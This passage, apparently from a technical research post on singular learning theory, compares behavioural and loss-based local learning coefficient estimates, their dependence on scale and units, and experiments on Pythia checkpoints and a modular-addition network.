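The whole gradient at the checkpoint and any downward curvature there come from the last term. This term is zero if the checkpoint reproduces every label. On the population loss, it is also zero if the checkpoint's output for each input is the average label for that input. Similarly, the excess cross-entropy equals the KL divergence if the checkpoint's predicted probabilities match the true ones for every input. In each of these cases, the two estimates are identical at any t and γ.

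They are nearly identical if the errors are small. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, averages over the same samples can differ by at most

2·√( t·L(w*) · t·(average of L_B) ).

For networks that learn modular addition, with t = 30 and a training loss of 0.001 after memorization, a behavioural estimate of 100 would differ from the estimate based on the training loss by at most 3.5. The fall in the estimate during grokking should therefore also appear with the behavioural loss on the training inputs.

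At a minimum where errors remain, the behavioural coefficient can be higher or lower than the ordinary one. Bushnaq and colleagues, however, claim that it is always at least as high, because matching the checkpoint's outputs is a stricter requirement than matching its loss. A network with a single parameter w that outputs (cos w, sin w) fits their claim. If the label is (0, 0), the loss is 1 for every w, so the ordinary coefficient is 0, while the behavioural coefficient is 1/2.

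But the claim fails for a network that outputs w² when the label is −1. The training loss is (w² + 1)², which has its minimum at w = 0. Near that point the excess loss is about 2w², so the coefficient is 1/2. The behavioural loss is w⁴, with a coefficient of 1/4. The stricter requirement constrains which parameters have zero excess loss, but the coefficient also depends on how fast the loss rises away from them. The two coefficients are equal if, near the checkpoint, the excess training loss stays between two fixed positive multiples of the behavioural loss.

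### The estimate still depends on scale

The slope is only one reason why the estimate depends on the sampler's settings. Bushnaq and colleagues propose to treat the dependence on scale as a feature. They drop the limit of vanishing excess loss and define a coefficient at a chosen excess loss e:

λ(e) = e · d(log V(e)) / de.

Their example is the loss c²w² + w⁴ with a small c. The two terms are equal at w = c, where the loss is 2c⁴. Well above that level the quartic term dominates and λ(e) is close to 1/4, and well below it λ(e) is close to 1/2. For c = 0.1, λ(e) is 0.26 at e = 0.01 and 0.495 at e = 0.000001. They define the effective parameter count as 2λ(e) for the behavioural loss. How to choose e is an open problem, though one suggestion is to use the variation between networks trained with different random seeds.

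Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, fix the scale too, but measure the volume itself instead of its exponent. They estimate a probability of about 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million that a random initialization would land within 0.01 nats of KL divergence from Pythia-31M, a small language model. This volume shrinks during training, which they interpret as growing complexity.

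*Bridging Singular Learning Theory* has the most detailed measurements that use a checkpoint's own predictions as the target. It studies 154 checkpoints of Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on strings of brackets. The experiments move one of the model's 144 components (attention heads and blocks of ordinary neurons) at a time. For small t, they draw 256 random displacements per component and weight each by exp(−t·KL). For larger t, they estimate the eigenvalues of F and apply the quadratic formula.

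In the quadratic formula, the estimate depends on t and γ only through their ratio, t/γ. As this ratio rose from 10,000 to 1,000,000, the typical estimate grew about fourfold with each tenfold increase. Beyond that it grew faster, by a factor of 6.7 and then 8.4. The eigenvalues of F have no gap between directions that matter and directions that don't, so the estimate never levels off. A checkpoint can therefore be an exact minimum and still have no single value that could be called its complexity.

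The units of the parameters matter as well. When t/γ is small, the estimate is t/γ times half the trace of F. The experimenters computed this half-trace in two ways, measuring displacements relative either to the typical weight size at the end of training or to the typical weight size at the checkpoint itself. These are the results for one attention head in the first layer:

| Training step | 0 | 512 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 32,000 | 143,000 |
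|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative to final weight size | 0.167 | 0.084 | 0.038 | 0.026 | 0.036 | 0.054 |
| Relative to current weight size | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.011 | 0.019 | 0.039 | 0.054 |

Over the whole run, the first measure falls to a third of its initial value and the second rises fivefold. The experimenters prefer the fixed units because a displacement then means the same change of weights at every checkpoint. That is sensible, but the true coefficient would be the same in both units, so if the curve is supposed to show whether a component became more complex, its direction should not depend on the choice of units.

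The measurements contain information about the network's function. The experimenters switched off each component at each checkpoint and measured how far the predictions moved. Changes in this effect between neighbouring checkpoints correlated with changes in the trace of F, with a median partial rank correlation of 0.51. Most of that was a trend shared by the whole model, since pairing a component's trace with the typical effect across all components gave 0.50. The estimate at t/γ = 1,000,000 was more specific to each component, with a correlation of 0.40 for the component's own effect and 0.13 for the typical one. But for the 26 components known to carry out the bracket task, the correlation was only 0.09. The measurements and the effect of switching off a component are both based on distance from the intact network's predictions, so neither shows whether a component makes the predictions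 better.

No one seems to have published curves of SGLD estimates throughout training that use each checkpoint's own outputs as the target. The SGLD runs on Pythia-1B used the correct closing brackets as the target, and the chains moved each weight by several times its typical size. A behavioural loss would not prevent such large movements where the loss is flat, because the noise alone moves the sampler there.

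*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* has the closest experiment, which used the outputs of a one-layer transformer as the data for estimating the coefficients of heads in a two-layer one. The estimates resembled those on ordinary text early in training and began to diverge around the stage when heads learn to attend to the previous token. But because the target is another network's output, the two-layer model's checkpoints are generally not minima of this loss, and the slope term remains.
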